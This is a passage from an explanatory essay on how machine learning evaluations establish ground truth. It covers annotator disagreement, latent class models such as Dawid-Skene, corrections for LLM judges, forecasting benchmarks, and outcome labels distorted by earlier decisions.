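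The simplest way to do this is to keep the whole distribution, here 60% abusive and 40% acceptable, and compare it with the model's probabilities. A model that gives the comment a 60% probability of being abusive then scores better than one that gives 99%, because it has correctly predicted how readers will react. Scoring against a single majority label would reverse that ranking. The distribution also shows how much agreement is possible, since no model can match a randomly chosen reader of this comment more than 60% of the time.

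But a distribution does not explain why people disagreed. Some of the four who chose "acceptable" may have different standards, while others may have been tired or misread the comment. Chew and colleagues offer a model that separates these causes. Older statistical models mostly try to recover one true label and estimate each annotator's accuracy, but theirs asks where the disagreement comes from. It splits the error that annotator $i$ makes on item $j$ on occasion $t$ into

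$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendency (such as carelessness or lack of expertise), and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers the circumstances, such as fatigue or a noisy room. For tasks where people may legitimately differ, they add a term $\delta_{ij}$ for how annotator $i$ interprets item $j$. A single ground truth makes sense if most of the variation comes from the items. If most of it comes from the annotators, or from pairs of annotators who consistently see things the same way, the project should keep their labels separate.

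Chew and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and write down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators judged the whole pool of labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The researchers could then define an error either as a departure from the consensus or as a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected.

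The odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items under the first definition. Under the second, ambiguity slightly reduced the odds, and nearly all the variation came from differences between annotators. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths suit this task better than a single shared truth.

That conclusion seems too strong. The measure of ambiguity was calculated from the annotations themselves, so it would partly correlate with departures from the consensus by construction. When the annotators judged each other's labels, the items accounted for a variance of 0.94, the judges for 1.16, and particular pairs of annotators for only 0.23. The variance for judges could be large simply because some of the four were stricter than others. The second definition also counts someone who makes the same mistake twice as consistent, so it can't distinguish a considered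 opinion from a stable error. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators could also agree because they use the same shortcut, or disagree because only some have the relevant expertise.

### One ground truth or several?

Högberg and colleagues recommend that researchers build several ground truths for the same problem and compare a model's results on each. In their view, every ground truth comes from choices about what to observe, which categories to use and who labels the data. Researchers who try only one set of choices can't tell how much their results depend on it.

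Högberg and colleagues give the example of a project to map the surface of Mars, partly to choose a landing site for a rover. The first model sorted the terrain into 14 types and was 74% accurate. The researchers then grouped the same labelled terrain into 5 broader types and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues argue that neither ground truth is the right one until we know what the map is for. Someone choosing a landing site would have to decide which distinctions matter and how much accuracy they need.

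The example is a good reason to report both figures, but it is weaker evidence that there are several truths. The two sets of labels differ in how finely they classify, so they need not contradict each other, just as an animal can be both a spaniel and a dog. The higher score is also partly due to easier marking. If a model confuses two kinds of sand, the mistake disappears once both count as "sand", and no correct answer becomes wrong. So the 92% doesn't show that the second model is better at recognizing Martian terrain.

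Similarly, the radiologists in the hospital study of the chest X-ray tool changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue. They did this because they wanted the label to show whether somebody needed to look at the X-ray soon, not because their view of enlarged hearts had changed.

Another example from Högberg and colleagues shows where a single standard is still necessary. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the site from before and after the impact. A crater that formed last year in a place nobody had photographed earlier would not count as fresh. Högberg and colleagues are right that someone chose this definition, but the date of the impact does not depend on it. If the question is whether the crater is recent, the label "not fresh" is wrong, and calling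 it a second ground truth would hide the mistake.

Developers who can score a model on several ground truths may also be tempted to advertise only the best result. To prevent this, they would need to say in advance which set of labels matches the intended use, or publish all the scores. Högberg and colleagues accept that extra ground truths cost money, but think that overestimating a model can cost more.

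Annotators' separate answers are worth keeping even when the question has a correct answer. If four out of five radiologists think a lump is harmless and one thinks it is cancer, one side is wrong. A model that predicts the 80:20 split perfectly has learned to predict radiologists' opinions, which doesn't establish whether the lump is cancer. But a majority vote would record "harmless" and erase the only sign that someone should check the diagnosis.

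## Can accuracy be estimated when no label is trusted?

If five radiologists label the same cases and no biopsies are available, researchers can still measure how often each radiologist disagrees with the others. Latent class models use this record to estimate accuracy without assuming that any label is correct. They treat the true answer as a hidden, or latent, category and search for the accuracies that best explain the pattern of agreement. The estimates depend on an assumption about how the radiologists' errors are related. Usually the errors are assumed to be independent given the true answer, which is false when radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

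### Three sources and some algebra

Suppose three sources answer the same yes-or-no questions. They could be annotators, models or medical tests. Assume that each source is wrong equally often whether the true answer is yes or no, and that the sources make their mistakes independently of one another. If sources 1 and 2 have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, their rate of agreement is

$$A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

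The algebra gets simpler on a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1. Let $u = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$ for each source and $c = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$ for each pair. Then $c_{12} = u_1u_2$, and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels everything except source 1:

$$u_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 82% of the items, and source 3 agrees with each of them on 74%. The values of $c$ are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48, so $u_1^2$ is 0.64, $u_1$ is 0.8, and source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for source 2 and 80% for source 3.

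The formula's estimates become wrong if sources 1 and 2 share some errors. Suppose each is still right 90% of the time, but they are both wrong on 6% of the items instead of 1%, which raises their agreement to 92%. Source 3 still makes its mistakes independently, so its agreement with each of them stays at 74%. The formula now gives 95.8% for sources 1 and 2, and 76.2% for source 3. It overestimates the accuracy of sources 1 and 2 by almost six points each, and underestimates that of source 3 by almost four because source 3 doesn't share their errors.

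Nobody could detect the shared errors from the agreement rates. Three sources with independent errors and accuracies of 95.8%, 95.8% and 76.2% would all agree on 70% of the items. Source 3 would disagree with the other two on 22%, and sources 1 and 2 would each be the one that disagrees on 4%. The sources with shared errors produce exactly the same percentages. Collecting more items would give more precise estimates of these percentages, but it would not help distinguish the two cases.

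### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Real sources are seldom wrong equally often in both directions. A cautious doctor, for example, may raise many false alarms but miss few cases. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, therefore gave each source a table of error rates, now called a confusion matrix, listing how often it gives each answer for each true category. They applied the method to five anaesthetists who had rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

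Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that item $i$ truly belongs to category $j$, and let $n_{il}^{(k)}$ be the number of times source $k$ gave item $i$ the answer $l$. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Guess the true answers. A majority vote is a common starting point, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), a quicker variant, also begins with one.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Calculate how common each category is, $p_j$, and how often source $k$ answers $l$ when the truth is $j$:

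$$\pi_{jl}^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ij}\,n_{il}^{(k)}}{\sum_i T_{ij}\sum_{m} n_{im}^{(k)}}$$

3. Use those error rates to update the guesses, giving more weight to reliable sources:

$$T_{ij} \propto p_j \prod_k \prod_l \big(\pi_{jl}^{(k)}\big)^{n_{il}^{(k)}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the algorithm currently estimates that one annotator is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, and that yes and no are equally common. The strong annotator says yes to an item and the other two say no. That pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The algorithm therefore puts the chance of yes at 80% and labels the item yes, against the majority.

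Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It reliably moves towards error rates that make the recorded answers more probable, but these may not be the true error rates. For instance, if every source in the three-source example were wrong as often as it is now right, the agreement rates would be identical, so evaluators have to assume that the sources are better than guessing. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining LLM judges' verdicts without reference answers, builds this assumption into its version of the algorithm by drawing each judge's starting accuracy at random from between 50% and 100%.

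Small datasets are also a problem. Five anaesthetists and four categories require 60 error rates, and the algorithm often sets some of them to exactly 0 or 1. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, points out that this is usually implausible and happened in the 1979 paper. If the estimated rate at which a source gives a label is zero for some true answer, the algorithm rules out that answer whenever the source gives that label. The package defaults to a Bayesian version, whose prior assumptions can keep the rates away from 0 and 1.

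The algorithm can work well. *BayesPath* (2026) used a modified form to learn which tissues a pathology model confuses. The model labelled several views of each slide, and *BayesPath* counted the views together as one vote because the model's mistakes on one slide are likely to be related. Without any true labels, the algorithm recovered the model's main misreadings, such as heart tissue read as muscle. The researchers could confirm this only because they also had the true tissue types.

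Many projects have no such check and use the algorithm's output as the ground truth. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of about 9,000 video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, took its labels from the Dawid-Skene algorithm. If most of the annotators had mistaken tiredness for boredom, the algorithm would have rated them as accurate and given little weight to annotators who could distinguish the two.

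The hidden category is whatever best explains the agreement, which may not be what the project is meant to measure. Menten and Lesaffre list a shared target as a critical assumption of latent class models: all the tests must respond to the same underlying disease. With the swear-word guideline, the hidden category would be comments that contain swear words, not abusive comments.

### Counting the unknowns

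A latent class model is identifiable if it has a unique answer, apart from the mirror image. A first check is to compare the number of unknowns with the number of observed frequencies. On a yes-or-no question, the unknowns are each source's false positive and false negative rates, plus the share of true yeses. The observed frequencies are how often each combination of answers occurred. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the two counts for sources with independent errors.

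| Sources | Unknown quantities | Independent facts in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

With two sources, many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well, so the result depends on what other assumptions or information the researcher adds. At least three sources are therefore needed, whether a question has two possible answers or more.

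*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene on just two language models that classified code comments. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and added a prior that favoured accurate classifiers. These choices make the procedure workable, but the resulting estimates depend heavily on them. If both models misclassify a comment in the same way, the algorithm has no third classification to compare with theirs.

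### Two tests and two populations

A second population can take the place of the third source. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) considered two imperfect tests given to everyone in two groups with different disease rates. The results from each group provide three independent numbers, for a total of six. If the tests have the same error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each group.

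Their example was two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

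Almost everyone in the school district was healthy, so a lone positive there was probably a false alarm. Most people in the sanatorium had the disease, so many of the lone negatives there were probably misses. The equations combine both kinds of evidence to estimate disease rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The estimated false positive and false negative rates are 0.7% and 3.4% for the Mantoux test, and 1.6% and 3.1% for the Tine test.

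Hui and Walter suggest that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less safe in their own example, the Mantoux and Tine tests for tuberculosis, because both look for a hard swelling on the arm. A patient whose skin did not react would pass as healthy on both, which would make the estimated false negative rates too low. They compared their estimates with results from 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, so there was no sign of a large error. Because all of these patients had tuberculosis, the comparison could not check the false positive rates.

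The assumption that error rates stay the same in both groups can also fail. Walter and Irwig describe an analysis of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, in which the statistician expected heavier infections, and therefore fewer missed cases, where the disease was common. The same could happen if a moderator and a classifier both label comments from a polite forum and a hostile one. The design assumes that each misses the same share of abuse on both forums, but abuse on the hostile forum is probably blunter and easier to spot.

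### What medical statisticians concluded

Walter and Irwig's main example shows how dependence can go unnoticed in real data. Three experienced radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, latent class model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
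| False negatives, latent class model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False negatives, compared with majority | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Reader 2 looks like the weakest of the three. But Walter and Irwig point out that this reader may have used different criteria, and that the figures are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 sharing errors. In that case reader 2, like source 3 in the example above, would be rated poorly for making different mistakes. Estimating the model's seven unknowns uses all seven facts in the table, leaving none to test which explanation is right. The false negative rates are also very imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition.

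In their review, Walter and Irwig call the assumption that errors are independent statistically convenient but often dubious in practice. Some patients are harder to diagnose, and clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same ones. These shared errors make the estimated error rates too low. They cite an analysis by Pamela Vacek, which found that this generally happens in the Hui-Walter design too, and that the estimated disease rate can be too high or too low. Walter and Irwig still prefer latent class models to kappa, which depends on how common the disease is, and they recommend at least three observers.

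With a fourth source, the data supply 15 facts for estimating nine unknowns, so a statistician can check whether independent errors fit the data. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may miss dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes. Even a clear failure doesn't show which sources share errors. Four sources form six pairs, and each pair's errors may be related among items whose true label is yes, items whose true label is no, or both. This makes 12 possible dependencies, but only six facts are left over to estimate them after accounting for the nine unknowns.

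Statisticians have since developed many models that allow for dependence, but the analyst has to choose one. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite two studies in which models with different forms of dependence all fitted well but gave different accuracies for the same tests. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that the estimated accuracies are right. Bayesian versions use expert opinion or earlier studies to narrow the possibilities, so their estimates are only as independent as those sources.

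These warnings apply with more force to language models, which often share errors even when different companies made them. *ExeCRE* (2026) uses Dawid-Skene to judge programs that a language model has generated. It runs them on the same inputs, compares their outputs and estimates how reliable each program is, assuming their errors are independent. This should work well for detecting random bugs. But if most of the programs are based on the same misreading of the task, their outputs will agree, and a correct program will get a low score.

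### Adding a small trusted sample

A few trusted labels would resolve the three-source example. If experts establish the right answer for 200 random items, they will find source 1 wrong on about 20 of them, rather than the roughly eight predicted by the misleading accuracy estimate of 95.8%. They will also find sources 1 and 2 both wrong on about 12 items, while the model that assumes independent errors predicts fewer than one. The experts can count the shared errors directly instead of making assumptions about them.

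Trusted labels can also correct a cheap source that has graded far more items than the experts could. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. To estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable, they start from the average of the model's grades and add the average difference between the human and model grades on the trusted sample:

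$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's grade, $Y$ is the human grade, $N$ is the large number of items that only the model has graded, and $n$ is the size of the trusted sample.

Suppose an LLM judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 80% of them. On another 200 answers drawn at random from the same pool, the judge passes 82% and human experts pass 72%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is ten points too high, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 answers is 80% minus ten points, or 70%. The human figure of 72% is also a fair estimate, but the judge's higher pass rate on the sample suggests that those 200 answers were slightly better than the rest, and the correction adjusts for this.

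The method makes no assumption about why the judge errs or whether its errors are related to those of the chatbot. Survey statisticians have long used the same estimator under the name "difference estimator". The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the differences between the human and model grades, and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the model's grades. With 10,000 answers the last term hardly matters, so the precision depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. If the judge passed 24 of the 200 answers that the humans failed, and failed four that they passed, the margin is about 5.1 points. The human grades alone would give 6.2.

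A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human grades alone. If the judge passed 40 answers that the humans failed and failed 20 that they passed, the corrected rate would still be 70%, but the margin of error would grow to 7.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate. It calculates the weight from the data, so the judge has little influence if its grades are uninformative.

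### How much labelling can a judge save?

Using a model as a judge reduces the need for trusted labels less than one might hope, at least when evaluating the newest models. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of combining its grades with trusted labels can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge grades.

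The proof covers pass-or-fail grades and corrections that are right on average. The best possible saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's grades and the true ones. Access to the judge multiplies the value of each trusted label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

and Dorner and colleagues show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the tested model is right.

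An extreme case shows why a judge weaker than the model it grades helps so little. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the model is right whenever the judge is right and sometimes when the judge is wrong. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the judge makes the same one and passes the answer, so every answer the judge fails is correct. With the judge's help, 200 trusted labels are worth at most 225 in this case. Ranking several such models by the judge's grades alone puts them in exactly the reverse order, because better models disagree with the judge more often.

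A judge that usually agrees with humans can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can only be relied on to order two models correctly if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, that gap is 30 percentage points, but leading models often differ by only two or three.

In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested strong 2024 models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test. With pass-or-fail grades, the judge more than doubled the value of a trusted label only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. The judges are old now, but the theorem holds for any models,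 and it applies equally to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from 2 to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge with a tenth as many errors could in principle make each trusted label worth 20 labels used without the judge. In the example with 200 graded answers, the judge erred half as often as the chatbot, so the limit was 4, but the correction made each label worth only about 1.5.

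Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate itself. The underlying relation is

$$\text{judge's pass rate} = \theta\,t + (1-\theta)\,w$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, $t$ is the share of good answers that the judge passes and $w$ is the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. Epidemiologists have used the same relation since the 1970s to correct disease rates, sometimes with impossible results such as a negative number of patients. The 2026 method puts constraints on the estimate and has a version for judges whose error rates differ between kinds of answer. With the numbers above, the plain relation gives about 68% instead of 70%. The gap is well within the margin of error, but it shows that the two corrections make different use of the same sample.

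*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that correcting a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make its choices worse. On a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, so penalising it made the judge worse at picking the best summaries. On another dataset, Nectar, the judge found 52% of the top two answers after the same correction, down from 58%. The correction helped on a third dataset, where human labellers did not favour longer answers. A judge's grades alone can't show whether longer answers are better or the judge is just biased towards them. Nectar doesn't really settle this either, because its reference rankings came from GPT-4, which the paper notes also favours detail.

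### If the trusted labels are wrong

All of these corrections assume the labels in the small sample are true. Suppose one answer in ten is fluent but false, and both the judge and the experts pass these answers. The true pass rate in the example is then 60%. The experts' grades still differ from the judge's by ten points, so the formula still gives 70%, with a margin of about five points, which excludes the true rate. Grading 2,000 answers instead of 200 would shrink the margin to less than two points, but the estimate would still be 70%.

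Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the sample as "trusted but scarce", and their guarantee covers only random sampling error. Because a team needs so few labels, it can at least put more effort into each one, for instance by giving the experts an hour to look up facts that they would otherwise judge from memory. The corrected rate then estimates what those experts, working that carefully, would have said about all 10,000 answers.

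## Can real-world outcomes replace judged labels?

Experts grading answers from memory may make the same mistakes as the model. But some labels need no expert judgement because they record what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a forecast came true.

Riezler's two remaining remedies are to use outside tasks and to use data that people produced for their own purposes. Both can remove the circularity, but many recorded outcomes depend on someone's earlier prediction, which can reintroduce it.

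### Scoring a parser by its usefulness

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The usual test compares its output with a treebank, including the treebank's mistakes. The alternative is to build the parser into a larger system and see whether that system improves.

Riezler reports that parsers ranked differently when judged by their effect on biomedical search than when tested on a treebank of newspaper text. The experiment he cites, *Task-oriented Evaluation of Syntactic Parsers and Their Representations* (Miyao, Sætre and colleagues, 2008), supports a weaker claim. It tested eight parsers in a program that finds pairs of proteins described as interacting in biomedical papers, which is a different task from search. The program's F1 score was 51.1% with no parser, and between 54.5% and 56.1% with any one of the seven parsers trained on newspaper text,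 when their output was in a common format. Miyao and colleagues call the parsers almost equally accurate and report no change in ranking.

The experiment showed how much retraining the parsers on biomedical text helped the program, which a newspaper treebank could not show. Retraining one parser raised the program's score from 55.2% to 58.3%, while retraining others hardly raised it. That parser also processed the whole collection in about two minutes, while the slowest took over half an hour.

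A parser's score on an outside task also depends on the format of its output. The parser that reached 56.1% fell to 52.1% when the program received its output in a different format. That 4-point drop was larger than the difference between any two parsers in the common format. Miyao and colleagues warn that another task might give different results.

Riezler argues that such a test can't be circular because the task is external by definition. The task is external to the grammar, but it needs labels too. Here, people marked the interacting proteins in 225 abstracts. If the annotators and the program both mistook "A and B were present" for an interaction, the test would count the error as a success. Riezler also mentions work that tested whether navigation tasks were completed successfully. This is safer because a wrong turn usually leads to the wrong place, whatever an annotator thinks.

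### Data made for other reasons

Riezler's other remedy is found data. People write translations because somebody needs to read them, and film reviewers award stars to tell others what they thought. Neither group is trying to confirm a theory of language, so researchers can use the translations to test a translation system and the stars to test a program that detects whether a review is favourable.

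Found data are independent because people recorded them for their own purposes, but those purposes may not match the researcher's. A reviewer can praise the acting for three paragraphs and give the film two stars. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a code for pneumonia in hospital records could mean only that a doctor checked for it. Found data can also lose their independence over time. Machines now produce much of the web's text, so a translation collected there may come from a system like the one under test.

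Riezler makes a stronger claim for one variation, in which workers rephrase existing translations without seeing the original text. Riezler writes that this can never lead to the circularity found in expert annotation. The workers can't apply a theory of translation to an original they haven't read. But if the first translator misunderstood a word, every faithful paraphrase will repeat the mistake, and a system that misunderstands the same word will match them all.

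### Pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Outcome labels record what happened to someone or what they experienced. They can reveal differences between patients that expert grades don't, as with knee arthritis. Doctors commonly grade its severity from an X-ray, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either their pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale misses something inside it. A model trained and tested on radiologists' grades couldn't help decide between these explanations, because predictions that reflected anything missing from the scale would be scored as errors.

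In 2021, American researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain from the X-ray alone. They trained it on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients. In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

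The network can't have relied on race alone, because it also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. Part of the 43% might still come from the network recognising a patient's race from the image and using it to predict pain. A second network, trained without any Black patients, is better evidence because it could not have learned that they report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on the same number of images from a racially mixed group explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

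Pain is a noisy label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't identify which features of the knee it used. They calculated that replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. Pain labels don't measure whether surgery would relieve the pain in those knees.

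### Cost instead of illness

An accurately recorded outcome can still be the wrong one to predict. American hospitals use software to choose which patients with complex health needs get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the quantity of interest, illness.

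Patients who scored in the top 3% were automatically selected for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so their predicted costs were lower too. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

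Nobody had judged these labels, and the software had no part in producing them, but the labels and the predictions still shared errors. The software based its predictions on the previous year's insurance claims. A sick patient who struggles to see a doctor makes few claims one year and costs little the next. The software therefore predicts low need, and the recorded cost matches that prediction even though the patient is sick.

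Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so the real difference in illness may have been larger than one condition per patient.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting provides some of the best outcome labels, because a model can't have learned an answer that doesn't exist yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events and waits to see what happens. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. Its scoring is based on the Brier score,

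$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with an old human result.

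A rival contest avoids that objection by comparing people and AI systems in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

Even when the outcomes are independent, a good score may not reflect the model's own skill. ForecastBench gives many entrants a recent market price with each market question, and that price is itself a forecast by other people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, calculates what an entrant would score by copying that price.

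| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from Cassi AI | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than copying the market price. Dominus also writes that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown, but that test was somewhat harsh because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the question. The labels still aren't circular, because the events happened or didn't regardless of the market. But readers need the score for copying as a comparison to judge how well a model can forecast by itself.

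Waiting for events is slow, so some developers test on questions that have already been settled and try to keep the answers from the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. Even that small share could explain the whole lead, because a system may read many search results for each question and would need to know the answers to only about 3% of the questions.

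Real-world outcomes will never settle some questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers it an open question whether AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, there will be no outcome to check that forecast against.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

Many ordinary records include outcomes for only some people. A bank, for example, learns whether somebody repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision selects whose outcomes can be observed.

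Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the bank refuses 400 of them, including nearly everyone who is self-employed. A new model learns from the bank's past decisions and predicts that all 400 would fail to repay. The bank can check the model only on the 600 people who got loans. It is right about 540 of them, so the bank reports an accuracy of 90%. If most of the 400 would have repaid, the model has repeated the bank's mistake, but no repayment records will ever show this because those applicants never got loans.

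### Predictions that come true by themselves

A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, when it leads to a decision that produces a label that seems to confirm it. After a cardiac arrest, many patients arrive at hospital in a coma and need life support. If the doctors believe a patient will never wake, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The record then shows that the patient did not recover, as the doctors predicted. Some of these patients might have woken up if treatment had continued, but a model trained on these records will learn that patients like them never do.

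Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 such patients from one American hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them (61.7%), so their true labels can never be known. A panel of 38 experts had reviewed many of these cases and estimated how likely each patient would have been to recover. Each case used in the study had separate estimates from three experts.

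The team trained ten versions of a model, which differed only in how they handled the unknown labels. They tested each version on patients whose outcome was known, then applied it to the patients who had died after withdrawal. The table shows five of the versions. Its last column gives the share of those patients whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold that doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment.

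| Treatment of the unknown labels | AUROC on known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

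The ordinary test can't distinguish between these models, but their survival predictions differ widely for some of the withdrawn patients. For 323 of them, at least one of the ten versions predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the predictions ranged from under 5% to over 70%.

Some of the difference arises because the researchers converted each expert rating to the top of its range, so "very small chance" (1% to 5%) became 5%. This raised the expert-based models' predictions and helps explain why so few fell below 1%. But it can't explain the gap between the first three rows, which don't use the experts. The versions also ranked patients differently, with 74 patients in the most hopeful third according to one version and the least hopeful third according to another. The versions disagreed more about the withdrawn patients than about the others,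 so the usual variation between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

The first row is the clearest example of the circle. It rests on the assumption that every decision to withdraw life support is correct, which Schoeffer and colleagues describe as ubiquitous in biomedical research. If a hospital also tested its model on labels made this way, the model would gain a point each time it repeated a doctor's mistaken pessimism.

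Treatment can distort outcomes in the opposite direction too. Ghassemi and colleagues describe pneumonia patients with asthma, who were less likely to die because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A model trained on those records learns that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Its predictions may match the recorded deaths closely, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would take away the treatment that had kept those patients alive. Doctors' actions can mislead a model even when they don't change the outcome, as the orders behind sepsis labels did.

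### Leaving some decisions to chance

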